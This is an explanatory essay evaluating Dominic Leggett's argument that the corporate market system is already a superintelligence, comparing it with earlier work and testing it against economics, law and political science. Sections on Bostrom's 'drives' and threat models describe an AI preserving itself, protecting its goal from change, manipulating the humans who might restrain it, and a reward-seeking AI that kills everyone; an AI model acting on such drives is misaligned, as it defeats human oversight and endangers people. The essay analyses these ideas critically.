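# Feeding the Beast: Dominic Leggett's argument that corporate capitalism may already be a dangerous superintelligence

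## What Leggett claims, and earlier comparisons of corporations with AI

In the conference paper *Feeding the Beast* (2021), Dominic Leggett argues that the worldwide system of corporations and capital markets may already be a superintelligence, and that it endangers human survival. A superintelligence, in the sense popularized by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an intellect that far outperforms people at nearly everything. Philosophers and computer scientists have warned that people might one day build such a machine and fail to control it. Leggett replies that it "may already exist", made up of laws, money and people.

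The paper appears on pages 727 to 735 of the proceedings of the 2021 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), which met online from May 19 to 21. Few later works cite it, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence step by step as AI takes over their roles, quotes several of its sentences. Leggett's conference poster summarizes the whole argument. The quotations from Leggett below come from the poster, except for one from the paper, as quoted in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

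### What Leggett takes from Bostrom

Most of Leggett's vocabulary comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The definition doesn't specify what the intellect is made of. Bostrom's earlier paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) says it could be a single computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. This openness supports Leggett's argument, but the same passage of the 1998 paper explicitly excludes companies.

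Leggett also relies on Bostrom's account of how such an intellect would behave. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defended two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine might have no aim beyond counting the grains of sand on a beach. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, because those subgoals help achieve almost any goal. An agent whose goal lies in the future has a reason to survive until then, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. It also has a reason to keep its goal from changing, since it would stop working towards that goal if it came to have a different one.

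Leggett lists five of these subgoals, which he calls "drives": self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping the goal unchanged), cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and the acquisition of resources. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had used the word "drive", but Bostrom was wary of it because it suggests a felt urge. People file tax returns for instrumental reasons, for example, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. A market presumably feels nothing, so "drive" makes sense here only as a term for an instrumental subgoal.

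Bostrom argues that a sufficiently intelligent agent is likely to pursue these subgoals. Leggett instead presents them as capabilities that a superintelligence would need, and uses them as a checklist for recognising one. This inference is weaker than Bostrom's, because bacteria also preserve themselves and gather resources without any great intelligence.

Another of Bostrom's remarks is more helpful to Leggett. Bostrom suggests that software agents that can copy themselves and swap memories might have little reason to protect any particular body, and that survival for them would largely mean the continuation of their goals. Something similar could be true of an economy, where companies often go bankrupt but the companies that replace them continue to pursue profit.

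The danger arises when great capability serves a goal that leaves people out. Bostrom's stock example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which uses up the whole planet to make them. Leggett takes from Bostrom three ways in which a superintelligence could threaten humanity:

- Its goal could be incompatible with human survival, as in the paperclip case.
- It could protect its own existence and neglect the protection of human life.
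- It could learn to predict and control human decisions, which would make people its slaves in effect.

Leggett says that researchers who take these threats seriously assume that superintelligence is still some years away, and that its builders will be able to develop a means of control alongside it. If Leggett is right about the market system, the first assumption is false. The second is doubtful, because the state is the nearest thing to a means of control, and Leggett thinks that the system can buy the state.

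### The argument in steps

Leggett calls the whole system of corporations, investors and capital markets the "corporate market machine". The poster presents the case in short panels of text, without numbering. Put in order, the steps are these:

1. A computer is anything that turns inputs into outputs by following rules. Its material does not matter.
2. Markets meet this description. Supply and demand are the inputs, offers and contracts do the calculating, and the output is an allocation of resources. States and corporations are decision-making machines as well.
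3. Capital markets direct investment to wherever it earns the highest return. Limited liability, managers' duty to shareholders and competition between firms make return to capital the goal that overrides all others.
4. The resulting machine coordinates economic activity on a scale that no person could plan, and it has all of Bostrom's drives.
5. It therefore fits the definition of a superintelligence.
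6. Its single goal gives no value to human life, human welfare or the natural environment, except where these help to produce a return.
7. States protect human welfare only imperfectly, because money can buy politicians, voters and regulation. Computers also make the machine better at predicting and manipulating the people who might restrain it.
8. Conclusion: a superintelligence may already exist, and it threatens the survival of humanity.

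Leggett's example for the first step is Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century design for an entirely mechanical computer. The idea is that if gears can compute, so can a social arrangement with fixed rules. The traders inside it need not intend the overall result. Leggett adds that they have little choice about taking part, since most people can get food and shelter only by buying them, and that the feeling of freedom in a "free" market may be partly an illusion.

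The argument depends most on its fourth step, which the poster covers in a single paragraph. Leggett says the machine preserves itself by using economic power to control the channels that spread information and ideology, and by rewarding and punishing politicians and activists who might oppose it. He says the same methods protect its goal from change. It acquires natural resources and data because returns depend on them, and its cognitive enhancement is the growth of computing power, which market demand has paid for. Leggett offers no cases or figures for these claims on the poster. He also doesn't use the paragraph to check whether the machine outperforms people in each domain of Bostrom's definition. Apart from the claim about economic coordination, all the evidence concerns the drives.

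Leggett is cautious about whether the superintelligence exists, but he says that if it does, it is "almost certainly" an existential threat. The sixth step of his argument could also stand without the fifth, because a system that ignores human life in pursuit of one goal might do enormous damage while being far less than superintelligent.

Leggett argues that the whole system of traders, investors and corporations, together with the rules that states make for them, may already be a superintelligence. Any single firm is only a component. In the full paper, as quoted in *Gradual Disempowerment*, Leggett describes corporations as "machines that enforce a singleness of purpose" and as far better than individual capitalists at earning a return. But a firm that gave up this purpose would lose investment to its rivals, and the system would continue without it. In this argument, computers and AI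 improve a system that already existed.

### Earlier versions of the comparison

The idea that an institution is an artificial creature is much older than computing. Leggett cites the introduction to *Leviathan* (1651), where Thomas Hobbes called the state an "artificial man", bigger and stronger than a natural one. Hobbes meant this as praise, because people had made the artificial man to protect and defend them. Leggett uses the same image but doesn't share Hobbes's confidence, and argues that the corporate market machine can take over parts of the state and turn them away from human welfare.

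In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012), Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, argued that corporations fit AI's textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. They keep some of their knowledge in databases and memos and most of it in the heads and skills of their staff, and they draw inferences through business procedures. A large corporation is also a separate agent from its most powerful members. Apple fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which Kuipers thought would have been impossible if the two had been the same agent. And because corporations are subject to something like Darwinian selection, the survivors have a drive to survive, which a robot might not have.

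Kuipers's conclusion from this was milder than Leggett's. Kuipers thought the risk of a takeover by intelligent robots was "very small", and that corporations threatened people with subjugation rather than extinction, as with chickens and dairy cows. Kuipers also thought that corporations could become responsible members of society, and wanted a clear set of rights and responsibilities for them and for people. Kuipers put unions, churches, governments and non-profit organisations in the same "genus" as profit-making firms. Nine years later Kuipers was one of the four editors of the proceedings that contained Leggett's paper.

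A short blog post, Tim Maly's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* (2013), is closer in mood to Leggett's argument. Maly had been reading about an imaginary AI whose reward is a human pressing a button whenever it answers correctly. Once powerful enough, the AI kills everyone and sets up a faster way of pressing the button. Maly responded that "we already have one of those". In Maly's account, the pursuit of profit was for a long time close to human welfare, though never identical to it, and led to new products and better lives. Maly suggested that the system had perhaps since become able to reshape the planet to suit itself and had "gone feral", but framed this as a question and said it needed about a million caveats. The post includes an idea missing from the poster, that a misaligned system (one whose target differs from what people want) could look benign while it was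 weak.

Three more versions appeared in December 2017. An opinion piece at Common Dreams (2017) argued that futurists such as Bostrom were right to worry about a paperclip machine but had overlooked the one people had already made, the corporation. According to the piece, the inventors of the first corporate charters, like modern software engineers, believed their intentions were good. Leggett takes nearly the same position, but about the market system rather than the corporation.

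The science fiction writer Ted Chiang drew a different lesson in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017). Chiang discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang had found it strange that a machine clever enough to do this would never ask whether it was a good idea, but then realised that corporations behave in the same way. The people who run them are capable of asking, but capitalism does not reward them for it. Chiang concluded that the fear of superintelligent AI was probably sincere, but that technology executives imagined a machine that would stop at nothing because they ran their own companies in that spirit. For Chiang, the real worry was the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon. Chiang wanted companies to rethink how they practise capitalism, but did not want to abolish it.

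In a talk that month at the Chaos Communication Congress in Leipzig, Charles Stross, another science fiction writer, called corporations "very old, very slow AIs" and used their history as a guide to what newer kinds of AI would do (Stross 2017). Leggett treats return to capital as the only goal, but in Stross's account each company has a final goal of its own, such as making electric cars or selling life insurance. Making money is an instrumental goal that all companies share, as necessary to them as breathing is to mammals. Real companies also have several agendas at once, including the wishes of whoever is in charge. If Stross is right, the third step above is too strong, at least for individual firms.

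Other parts of Stross's talk support Leggett's choice to look at the whole system. Stross reported that the typical lifespan of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, had dropped from 60 years in the 1950s to under 20, which suggests that individual companies are not good at preserving themselves. He thought the car industry was not a pure paperclip maximiser on its own, but looked like one when combined with oil, road-building and insurance, an "ecosystem" in which about one and a quarter million people die on the roads each year. Stross credited regulation with seat belts and crumple zones, but it fails when industries supply their own regulators or when technology changes faster than the law.

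### Scott Alexander's reply to Chiang

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in January 2018 with *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. Alexander agrees that corporations resemble future AIs. He calls both "non-human optimizers", processes that steer the world towards some target, and counts evolution as another. Such a process can contain the knowledge that people care about many things without acting on it. The people who make up Facebook, for example, know the value of friendships away from the screen, but the company has no incentive to act on what they know. This also answers Chiang's puzzle about insight. It is in effect Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that being able to see that a goal is foolish does not give an optimizer a motive to drop it.

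Alexander objected to the conclusion Chiang drew from the likeness. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, and nobody takes that as proof that such plants are impossible. If corporations already behave like the feared AI, then dangerous optimizers are possible, and the fear looks more reasonable. Alexander also rejected the claim that technology executives had projected their own character onto machines, because the theory came from Bostrom at Oxford and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Silicon Valley took it up later. Some readers objected in the comments that Chiang's real subject was capitalism, which is fair for most of the essay. But Chiang also denied that sincere fears of AI were a sign of a real threat, and the likeness doesn't support that denial.

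None of this counts against Leggett, who never uses the market system to make AI look harmless. Leggett accepts Bostrom's reasons for fearing AI and applies them to the market system as well.

Two smaller points in the exchange do apply to Leggett's argument. Alexander warned that corporations resemble AIs in only some respects, and that pushing the comparison too far leads to serious mistakes. If the market system is an optimizer, that supports Leggett's argument only as far as the third step, and the claim of superintelligence in the fifth needs separate evidence. A commenter also thought that singling out corporations took a lot of motivated reasoning. Leggett's definition of a computer covers states as well as markets, and Kuipers put churches and unions in the same category as firms. To treat capitalism as a special case, Leggett needs to explain why capital markets should drive everyone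 inside them towards one goal when other institutions do not, and the only explanation given is the mechanism in the third step.

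## How corporations and markets come to maximise return to capital

Leggett singles out capitalism because capital markets push the people in them towards a single goal, whatever those people want. He starts with markets in general, which he treats as computers, and then describes three features of corporate capitalism that give the computer its goal.

### The market as a computer

Leggett treats a market's output as the allocation of goods that traders reach through their offers and contracts. In a perfect market this allocation is efficient, meaning no other set of trades would have produced larger total gains.

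*Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (Tubaro, 2009) gives a small example. Five buyers will pay at most 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 for a unit of a good, and five sellers will accept no less than 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Each trade creates a gain equal to the difference between the buyer's limit and the seller's. The total gain is largest, at 15, when three units sell at a price between 5 and 6. But if the buyer at 10 happens to trade with the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 7, and so on, the five trades gain 1 each, and the total is 5, a third of what was possible.

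Nobody in such a market knows all ten numbers. The economist Friedrich Hayek asked in 1945 how trading could still lead to the efficient result, and textbooks usually explain this by assuming that all traders maximise their own gains. Leggett makes the bolder claim that markets can sometimes coordinate efficient outcomes "irrespective of the actions of individual traders". The best-known evidence for something like this comes from an experiment in which computer programs traded at random.

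### The zero-intelligence traders

The experiment grew out of a course on program trading that Shyam Sunder taught at Carnegie Mellon University after the stock market crash of 1987. His students wrote trading programs and wanted to compete against one written by him. Sunder (2023) recalls in *The importance of structural rationality* that he and Dan Gode responded with a one-line strategy that picked prices at random, but never a price that would make a loss. It did so well that they spent months looking for bugs.

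They published the results as *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder 1993). *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley 2012) describes the design. Each market had 12 traders, divided into buyers and sellers, who knew only their own values or costs. They traded in a continuous double auction, where anyone can post a bid or an offer at any time and a trade takes place when the two meet or cross. The traders were graduate business students in some markets and programs in others. The programs drew whole-number prices at random from 1 to 200, and none had memory or learned. "Unconstrained" programs could trade at a loss, while "constrained" programs could not bid above their value or sell below their cost.

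Gode and Sunder ran all three types of trader under five patterns of supply and demand. They measured efficiency as the share of the possible gains that the traders achieved. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) reproduces the average results, in per cent:

| Traders | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 | Market 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained programs | 90.0 | 90.0 | 76.7 | 48.8 | 86.0 |
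| Constrained programs | 99.9 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 98.2 | 97.1 |
| Students | 99.7 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 90.2 |

The constrained programs did about as well as the students, and better in the fifth market. This is partly because a buyer with a high value draws its random bids from a wider range, and so tends to bid more than a buyer with a low value. Since the auction gives priority to the highest bid and the lowest offer, the most valuable trades tend to happen early. Gode and Sunder concluded that efficiency came largely from the structure of the auction, independent of the traders' "motivation, intelligence, or learning".

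Critics have objected to the word "motivation". Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, point out that no real market could enforce the no-loss rule, because the organisers don't know what a good is worth to each buyer. A trader who refuses losing trades is acting in their own interest, so the rule describes the traders rather than the market. Tubaro also concluded that the programs had more than zero intelligence. The table supports this criticism, since efficiency fell in every market when the programs could trade at a loss, and by half in one of them.

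The claim that prices settle where supply equals demand is even weaker. Cliff and Bruten showed in *Zero is Not Enough* that the programs' average prices can be far from that level when supply and demand are asymmetric. Gjerstad and Shachat found that the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for the constrained programs and 1.70 for people.

The experiment therefore supports a modest version of Leggett's claim. Traders don't need to understand the overall result or aim for it, but they must avoid losses and the auction must have suitable rules.

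It also leaves out costs and benefits to people outside the market. Economists call these externalities when the price doesn't include them. Suppose that each of the three units sold in Tubaro's example causes 6 worth of damage to the neighbours. The total damage of 18 exceeds the traders' gain of 15, but the market still scores 100%. The score also doesn't measure how the traders divide the gains.

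The more serious gap for Leggett's argument is that an efficient market need not maximise return to capital. If the three units in Tubaro's example sell at 5.5 each, the sellers make a combined profit of 7.5. A single company that owned all five units would do better to sell only two, at 8 each, for a profit of 12. The total gain would drop from 15 to 14, so the market would be less efficient but more profitable. Gode and Sunder's traders also invested nothing, and no firm in the experiment could grow. Leggett relies on limited liability, the duty to shareholders and competition for capital to explain why markets would maximise return to capital.

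### Limited liability

Limited liability means shareholders can lose no more than they invested, however much the company owes. According to Common Dreams, the first corporate charters offered this protection to encourage investors to finance risky expeditions to India and Southeast Asia. Leggett says limited liability lets a company pool money from a great many investors, most of whom then care only about the return.

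The rule can make a harmful project attractive. Suppose a company with 100 of capital considers a project with a 90% chance of earning 20 and a 10% chance of causing 500 worth of damage. For everyone together, the expected result is a loss of 32. But the shareholders can lose only their 100, so their expected result is a gain of 8.

Limited liability therefore removes one financial reason for shareholders to care about harm. They may still care for other reasons, such as moral objections or living near the factory. Limited liability also does little to explain harm that a company can easily afford to pay for, because the company remains liable for all its debts.

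### The duty to shareholders

Leggett's second mechanism is legal. He says managers must give priority to shareholder value, so anyone in a company who argues for other priorities, "from shop floor to CEO", risks losing their position. In the full paper, as quoted in *Gradual Disempowerment*, he adds that where regulation is weak, corporations can be "legally obliged to do harm to human welfare" if this is in the shareholders' interest.

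The most famous American case on shareholder primacy, the doctrine that shareholders come first, is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919), decided by the Michigan Supreme Court. The Ford Motor Company had made almost $60 million in the year to July 1916 and had built up a surplus of about $112 million. Henry Ford, who owned 58% of the shares, stopped paying special dividends. He planned to put the profits into expansion, and cut the price of a car from $440 to $360. He said his ambition was "to employ still more men" and to spread the benefits of the industrial system. The brothers John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of the shares, sued to force a dividend and stop the expansion.

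The court said that companies are run "primarily for the profit of the stockholders". People usually quote this sentence in support of shareholder primacy, although Rhee (2023) describes it as a gratuitous remark. The decision itself was more mixed. As Kawaguchi explains, the Supreme Court upheld the trial court's order to pay a dividend but not its ban on the new plant.

The court's restraint reflects the business judgment rule. According to Casebriefs' summary of *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co*, a corporation exists to make a profit for its shareholders, but courts will not interfere with the directors' business judgment. Directors who raise wages or reduce pollution can usually defend the decision as good for the company in the long run, and a court will rarely check whether they are right.

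Ford could have used this defence, and Roe's paper *Dodge v. Ford* (2021) suggests why he didn't. The company had a highly profitable monopoly, which it needed its workers' cooperation to keep, and Ford had raised their pay to motivate them and keep unions out. Saying so in court would have damaged the company's reputation with workers and customers. If Roe is right, Ford's apparent generosity was also a way to make money. This fits Leggett's view that companies pursue return to capital, but it means that Ford did so for his own reasons, before any court told him to.

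The case fits less well with Leggett's claim about expansion. Ford wanted to reinvest the profits and his shareholders wanted some of them paid out, so the duty to shareholders left a growing company with less money to reinvest. The shareholders could invest their dividends elsewhere, so Leggett's claim applies better to the whole system than to a single firm.

Later law gives companies more freedom than Leggett suggests. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby Stores* (2014), the US Supreme Court ruled that family-controlled companies could refuse on religious grounds to provide insurance for certain contraceptives. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Burwell v. Hobby Lobby Stores, Inc*, the Court observed that every state allows for-profit corporations to pursue charitable or religious purposes as well. It also said that modern corporate law does not require companies to pursue profit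 at the expense of everything else. These remarks have limited weight as corporate law, because the case was about religious freedom and the Court called its holding "very specific". Hobby Lobby's owners also agreed with each other, so the Court did not have to decide what managers owe to shareholders who object.

In the United Kingdom, section 172 of the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to promote the success of the company for the benefit of its members, who are normally its shareholders. Shareholders come first, but directors must also "have regard" to employees, suppliers, customers, the community and the environment. The section also lets a company adopt purposes other than the benefit of its members.

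Public benefit corporations, a legal form available in Delaware and many other American states, go further. In Delaware, their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. But only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty.

The legal premise is therefore too strong as Leggett states it. The law usually permits managers to avoid harm at some cost to profit, and founders can choose a legal form under which managers are expected to do so. Managers who do this may still lose their jobs, because shareholders elect the directors and can sell their shares to someone who would run the company differently. But that pressure comes from shareholders' wishes and power, which the law does not require them to use this way.

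### Competition for capital

Leggett's third mechanism could work even without a legal duty. He argues that the corporations with the highest return on capital can acquire more capital and expand, while less effective competitors can't. He adds that the corporations with the highest return will be the ones "most ruthless about ignoring other outcomes".

Suppose that two firms start with 100 each and reinvest everything they earn. The first earns 5% a year. The second earns 8%, because it ignores a harm that the first pays to avoid. After 30 years the first firm has about 432 and the second about 1,006. If the state then charges the second firm for the harm, the result depends on the size of the levy:

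| Second firm's return after the levy | Its capital after 30 years | Its share of all capital |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (no levy) | 1,006 | 70% |
| 6% | 574 | 57% |
| 4% | 324 | 43% |

Nobody in this example has to be greedy or obey a duty to shareholders. The managers of the second firm might not know about the harm. Capital ends up where returns are highest because high returns produce more capital. With no levy, the second firm's share would reach about 94% after a century. Outside investors would speed this up if they moved their money to the more profitable firm.

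The levy shows the limits of Leggett's claim about ruthlessness. Competition favours high returns, so it favours harm only while harm is profitable. In the example, a levy that takes more than three percentage points off the second firm's return gives the advantage to the cleaner firm. A smaller levy slows the harmful firm's growth but leaves it ahead. A firm that earned 8% by making a better engine would also win, and its customers would benefit. Whether competition serves people therefore depends on how fully prices reflect harm, which is usually up to the state. Leggett says the machine can buy regulation that keeps such costs out of prices.

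Competition also puts less pressure on firms to maximise returns than the example suggests. With no levy, the first firm's share falls from 50% to 30% in 30 years, but it still has more than four times the capital it started with. The firm would be in real danger only if its rival's growth also reduced the firm's own return, for instance by pushing down prices. A monopoly can afford to give up some profit, and an owner with 58% of the shares, like Henry Ford, can't be voted out. Where competition is strong, though, it could have most of the effect that Leggett attributes to the law.

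Leggett also thinks reinvestment gives the system a built-in incentive to expand. In the example without a levy, the two firms' combined capital grows from 200 to more than 1,400, and all of the new capital has to be invested somewhere. Leggett lists three outlets: extracting more resources, innovation, and creating markets in natural resources or human activities that previously had no price. If these outlets ran short, returns would probably fall and growth would slow, so the incentive does not guarantee endless expansion. Creating such markets can also help people. For example, charging for river pollution that was previously free is a standard remedy for an externality.

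### Comparison with Moloch

Many readers will connect this argument with Scott Alexander's well-known essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), though the paper's reference list doesn't include Alexander. Moloch is an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, and Allen Ginsberg used the name in his poem "Howl" for whatever makes modern life so bleak. Alexander uses it for competition that forces everyone into an outcome nobody wants.

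One of the essay's examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each owned by a different company and earning $1,000 a month before losses from pollution. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so the combined waste wipes out all the profits. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month. If every farm runs one, they all earn $700. But a farmer who switches off the filter saves $300 and loses only $1, earning $999 while the others earn $699. The others notice and start to do the same. Once 400 farms have stopped filtering, they earn $600 each, less than when everyone filtered, and the farms that still filter earn $300.

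Alexander draws a general rule from cases like this. When people compete for one thing, they may get a chance to gain more of it by sacrificing something else they value. Those who take the chance do well, and the rest must copy them or lose out. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that the argument seems to assume completely selfish behaviour, and suggests supposing that people are only 95% selfish. Even then, the farmers on the lake might not filter their waste. A farmer who gave other people's losses 5% as much weight as their own would count the $999 of damage to the other farms as about $50, much less than the $300 saved by not filtering, so an enforceable agreement to filter would work better.

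The rule is close to Leggett's third mechanism, but it applies to much more than capitalism. Alexander also discusses arms races, in which countries compete for military strength. He calls capitalism a big piece of Moloch but says that it "doesn't quite fit". He pictures Moloch as an agent to bring out how far the system "isn't an agent". Moloch has no goal of its own, and what people sacrifice depends on what they are competing for, whereas Leggett's machine is supposed to pursue one goal above all others.

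The fish farms are a problem for that part of Leggett's argument. They all compete for profit, but if they all stop filtering, none of them makes any. A machine that maximised return to capital would keep every filter running, as would a single owner of the thousand farms, because each filter costs $300 and prevents $1,000 of losses. Competition rewards a firm for earning more than its rivals, even if that lowers the return to capital as a whole. Leggett's three mechanisms explain why individual firms would chase profit at other people's expense, but they don't establish that the system obtains "the highest possible return to capital", as he claims.

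## Whether the market system counts as a superintelligence

A system that pursues profit imperfectly could still be extremely intelligent. Leggett argues that the market system is, citing its abilities to coordinate the economy, preserve itself, protect its goal, acquire resources and data, and increase its own processing power. The evidence is much better for some of these abilities than for others, and a few would be weak signs of intelligence even if the system had them.

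### Coordination and resources

Coordination is the strongest item on the list. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* mentions "I, Pencil", an essay about the many processes that go into making a pencil, each requiring skills that take a long time to learn. Nobody has to learn them all. A logger, for example, can use the price of wood to decide how much to cut without knowing anything about graphite.

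Doing better than a single planner is a weak test of superintelligence, since armies and ministries also do things that nobody could plan alone. But markets also seem to do better than organised planners. The Soviet Union had a large state planning agency and still suffered chronic shortages of consumer goods.

Groups often outperform individuals on a smaller scale too. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, reviewed seven studies, and groups did better in most of them. In a 1924 study, the average of several people's guesses at an object's weight was more accurate than the individual guesses, and larger groups were more accurate than smaller ones. But in a 1952 experiment with problems like those in Twenty Questions, groups of four did no better than pairs.

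Leggett is right that the market does something no person could do. But it does so in one domain, and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires superhuman performance in nearly all domains.

Companies also clearly acquire natural resources and data, though not always with much foresight. Canada had to close the cod fishery off Newfoundland in 1992 after decades of overfishing destroyed the stock that the industry's future returns depended on.

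### Self-preservation and political influence

Leggett says the machine preserves itself through its power over information and politics. If he is right, we would expect government policy to follow the wishes of business and the wealthy. The best-known US study of whether it does is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page.

Gilens and Page used 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes, asked between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal they estimated the level of support among people in the middle of the income distribution and among people at the 90th percentile. They also recorded the positions of major interest groups, and whether the government made the change within four years. The table shows how strongly each group's preferences predicted the outcome, first alone and then with the other two groups taken into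 account:

| Group | Alone | With the other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-income citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The influence of middle-income citizens almost disappears in the second column. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens had little or no independent influence, and several newspapers reported that the country was an oligarchy.

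Critics doubted that the method could support this conclusion. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, pointed out that the two income groups mostly wanted the same policies, which makes it hard to tell whose wishes the government was following. When Bashir tested the method on artificial data in which middle-income citizens had more than half as much influence as the affluent, it still estimated their influence at essentially zero in over 20% of trials. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, ran simulations with a related method, which compares only the policies on which income groups differ. Even after Enns corrected a bias in it, the method could not distinguish a government that followed only the rich from one that followed only the poor.

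*When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, takes a simpler approach to the same data and counts how often each group got its way. Majorities of middle-income and rich people agreed on 89.6% of the policies. On the 185 policies where they disagreed, the rich got their way 98 times (53%) and the middle 87 times (47%). The rich had an advantage in getting new policies passed. The government adopted 37% of the changes that only the rich wanted and 26% of those that only the middle wanted.

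Gilens used a different count and found that the affluent were twice as likely to get the policies they strongly favoured. Enns (2015) replied in *Reconsidering the Middle* that this result came from 5.1% of the data, and that equal treatment would have changed only about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004.

Much of this dispute matters less to Leggett's argument than the results for business groups, because the "affluent" in the data are not the owners of large amounts of capital. Enns notes that a family at the 90th percentile earned just over $155,000 in 2022, about what two public school teachers earned in Bakersfield, California. When Enns compared business groups with the public, business groups scored 2.37 and the public 3.11, a difference that was not statistically significant. Business seems to have had a good deal of influence over policy, but the public had at least as much.

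None of these figures covers billionaires. In an exchange with Enns in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?*, Andrew Gelman (2026) found it hard to imagine that influence doesn't rise steeply near the top. But he also pointed out that rich supporters had been unable to buy the New York mayoral election for Andrew Cuomo.

Leggett could also reply that power over information keeps some proposals from ever being discussed. A survey about existing proposals would miss this. Enns accepts that control of the agenda may help explain unequal outcomes, but Leggett offers no way to measure that control.

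Business sometimes loses openly. In 2011 Australia passed a law that made companies sell cigarettes in plain packets with large health warnings. Tobacco companies challenged it in the High Court and lost six to one, and Philip Morris failed with a separate claim under an investment treaty. This was a defeat for one industry rather than for the whole system, since investors can move their money elsewhere. A better test of whether the system can preserve itself is a government that wants to abolish it. Communist governments in Russia and China abolished their capital markets. Both countries reopened stock exchanges decades later, but largely because their leaders hoped markets would make the countries richer. Capital markets may survive mainly because people find them useful, which would not require the system to defend itself.

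### Protecting the goal and becoming smarter

According to Leggett, the same political methods also block attempts to give the machine a different goal. The law only partly supports this claim, because it already lets companies adopt purposes other than profit. Most still put profit first, but investors' preferences could explain that even if no one defended the goal.

Selection can keep a goal stable too. For billions of years, evolution has favoured organisms that reproduce, though nothing protects that tendency. If companies that earn high returns keep growing faster than the rest, return to capital could persist as a goal in the same way. That goal would then be hard to change, but its persistence wouldn't be a sign of intelligence.

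Leggett's evidence that the market's cognitive power is growing is the exponential growth in the speed and capacity of computers. Market demand paid for much of this, although the US military funded some early steps, including the ENIAC computer and the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. The argument is weakest in linking faster computers to a smarter market. If every trader buys a faster computer to get ahead of the others, the market may allocate capital no better than before. Leggett gives no measure of whether its decisions have improved.

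### Arbital's case against the comparison

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, argues that companies are superhuman only at work that divides well among many people. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any single engineer could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had tried to win at the board game Go in 2010, its best option would probably have been to let its strongest player play, and it would still have lost to the world champion. Similarly, Garry Kasparov won a chess match against a team that anyone in the world could join.

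According to the article, corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design. A companion article, Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, turns this into a test by defining an agent as "efficient" relative to people if they can't predict which way its estimates will be wrong and can't think of a better strategy for achieving its goals. Companies often fail this test. For example, a company's share price may rise as soon as it fires its chief executive, because many investors had known for years that the executive was a bad choice.

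Arbital also finds little sign of self-improvement in companies. Very few run internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a project will finish on time. The article suggests the results might embarrass overconfident managers. A company can hire more people or reorganise its staff, but it can't redesign their brains.

Those people also limit what a company will do. Arbital gives the example of a company that would profit from assassinating a rival's chief executive. The company would get most of the benefit, while the people who arranged the murder would risk prison. Even a tobacco company's employees might balk at a plan that would kill them. This is a good reason to doubt that a company would deliberately destroy humanity. It's a weaker reason to dismiss Leggett's main worry, a system that damages the environment as a side effect, because each employee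 can do a small and fairly harmless part of the work without anyone having to choose the final result.

One commenter on the companion article thought Arbital's standard was too demanding to settle much. A system could be smarter than people in only some ways and still be dangerous, and the commenter saw no sudden change in the danger when it became smarter in every way. That would support Leggett's warning, but not the claim that a superintelligence already exists.

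### How much more people help

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has a toy model of what a company gains by asking more people for ideas. Suppose that the quality of one person's ideas averages 100, with a standard deviation of 20. Everyone in a team suggests an idea, and the team uses the best one. If the ideas are independent and follow a normal distribution, the average quality of the best idea is:

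| People | Average quality of the best idea |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 |
| 10 | 131 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |
| 1 million | 197 |
| 8 billion | 228 |

Miles estimated the gain from a hundred people at about 25%, but the exact figure is 50%. The returns still diminish, with the first nine extra people adding 31 points, the next 90 adding 19, and the next 900 adding 15. A single thinker whose ideas averaged 170 would usually do better than a thousand ordinary people.

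The model overstates what companies can do in two ways. People with similar training tend to have similar ideas, so extra people add less than the table indicates. The model also assumes that the team will recognise the best idea. Miles gives the example of a move the program AlphaGo made in its 2016 Go match against Lee Sedol. A commentator took the move for a mistake, but it helped win the game. A committee of human players would probably have rejected it.

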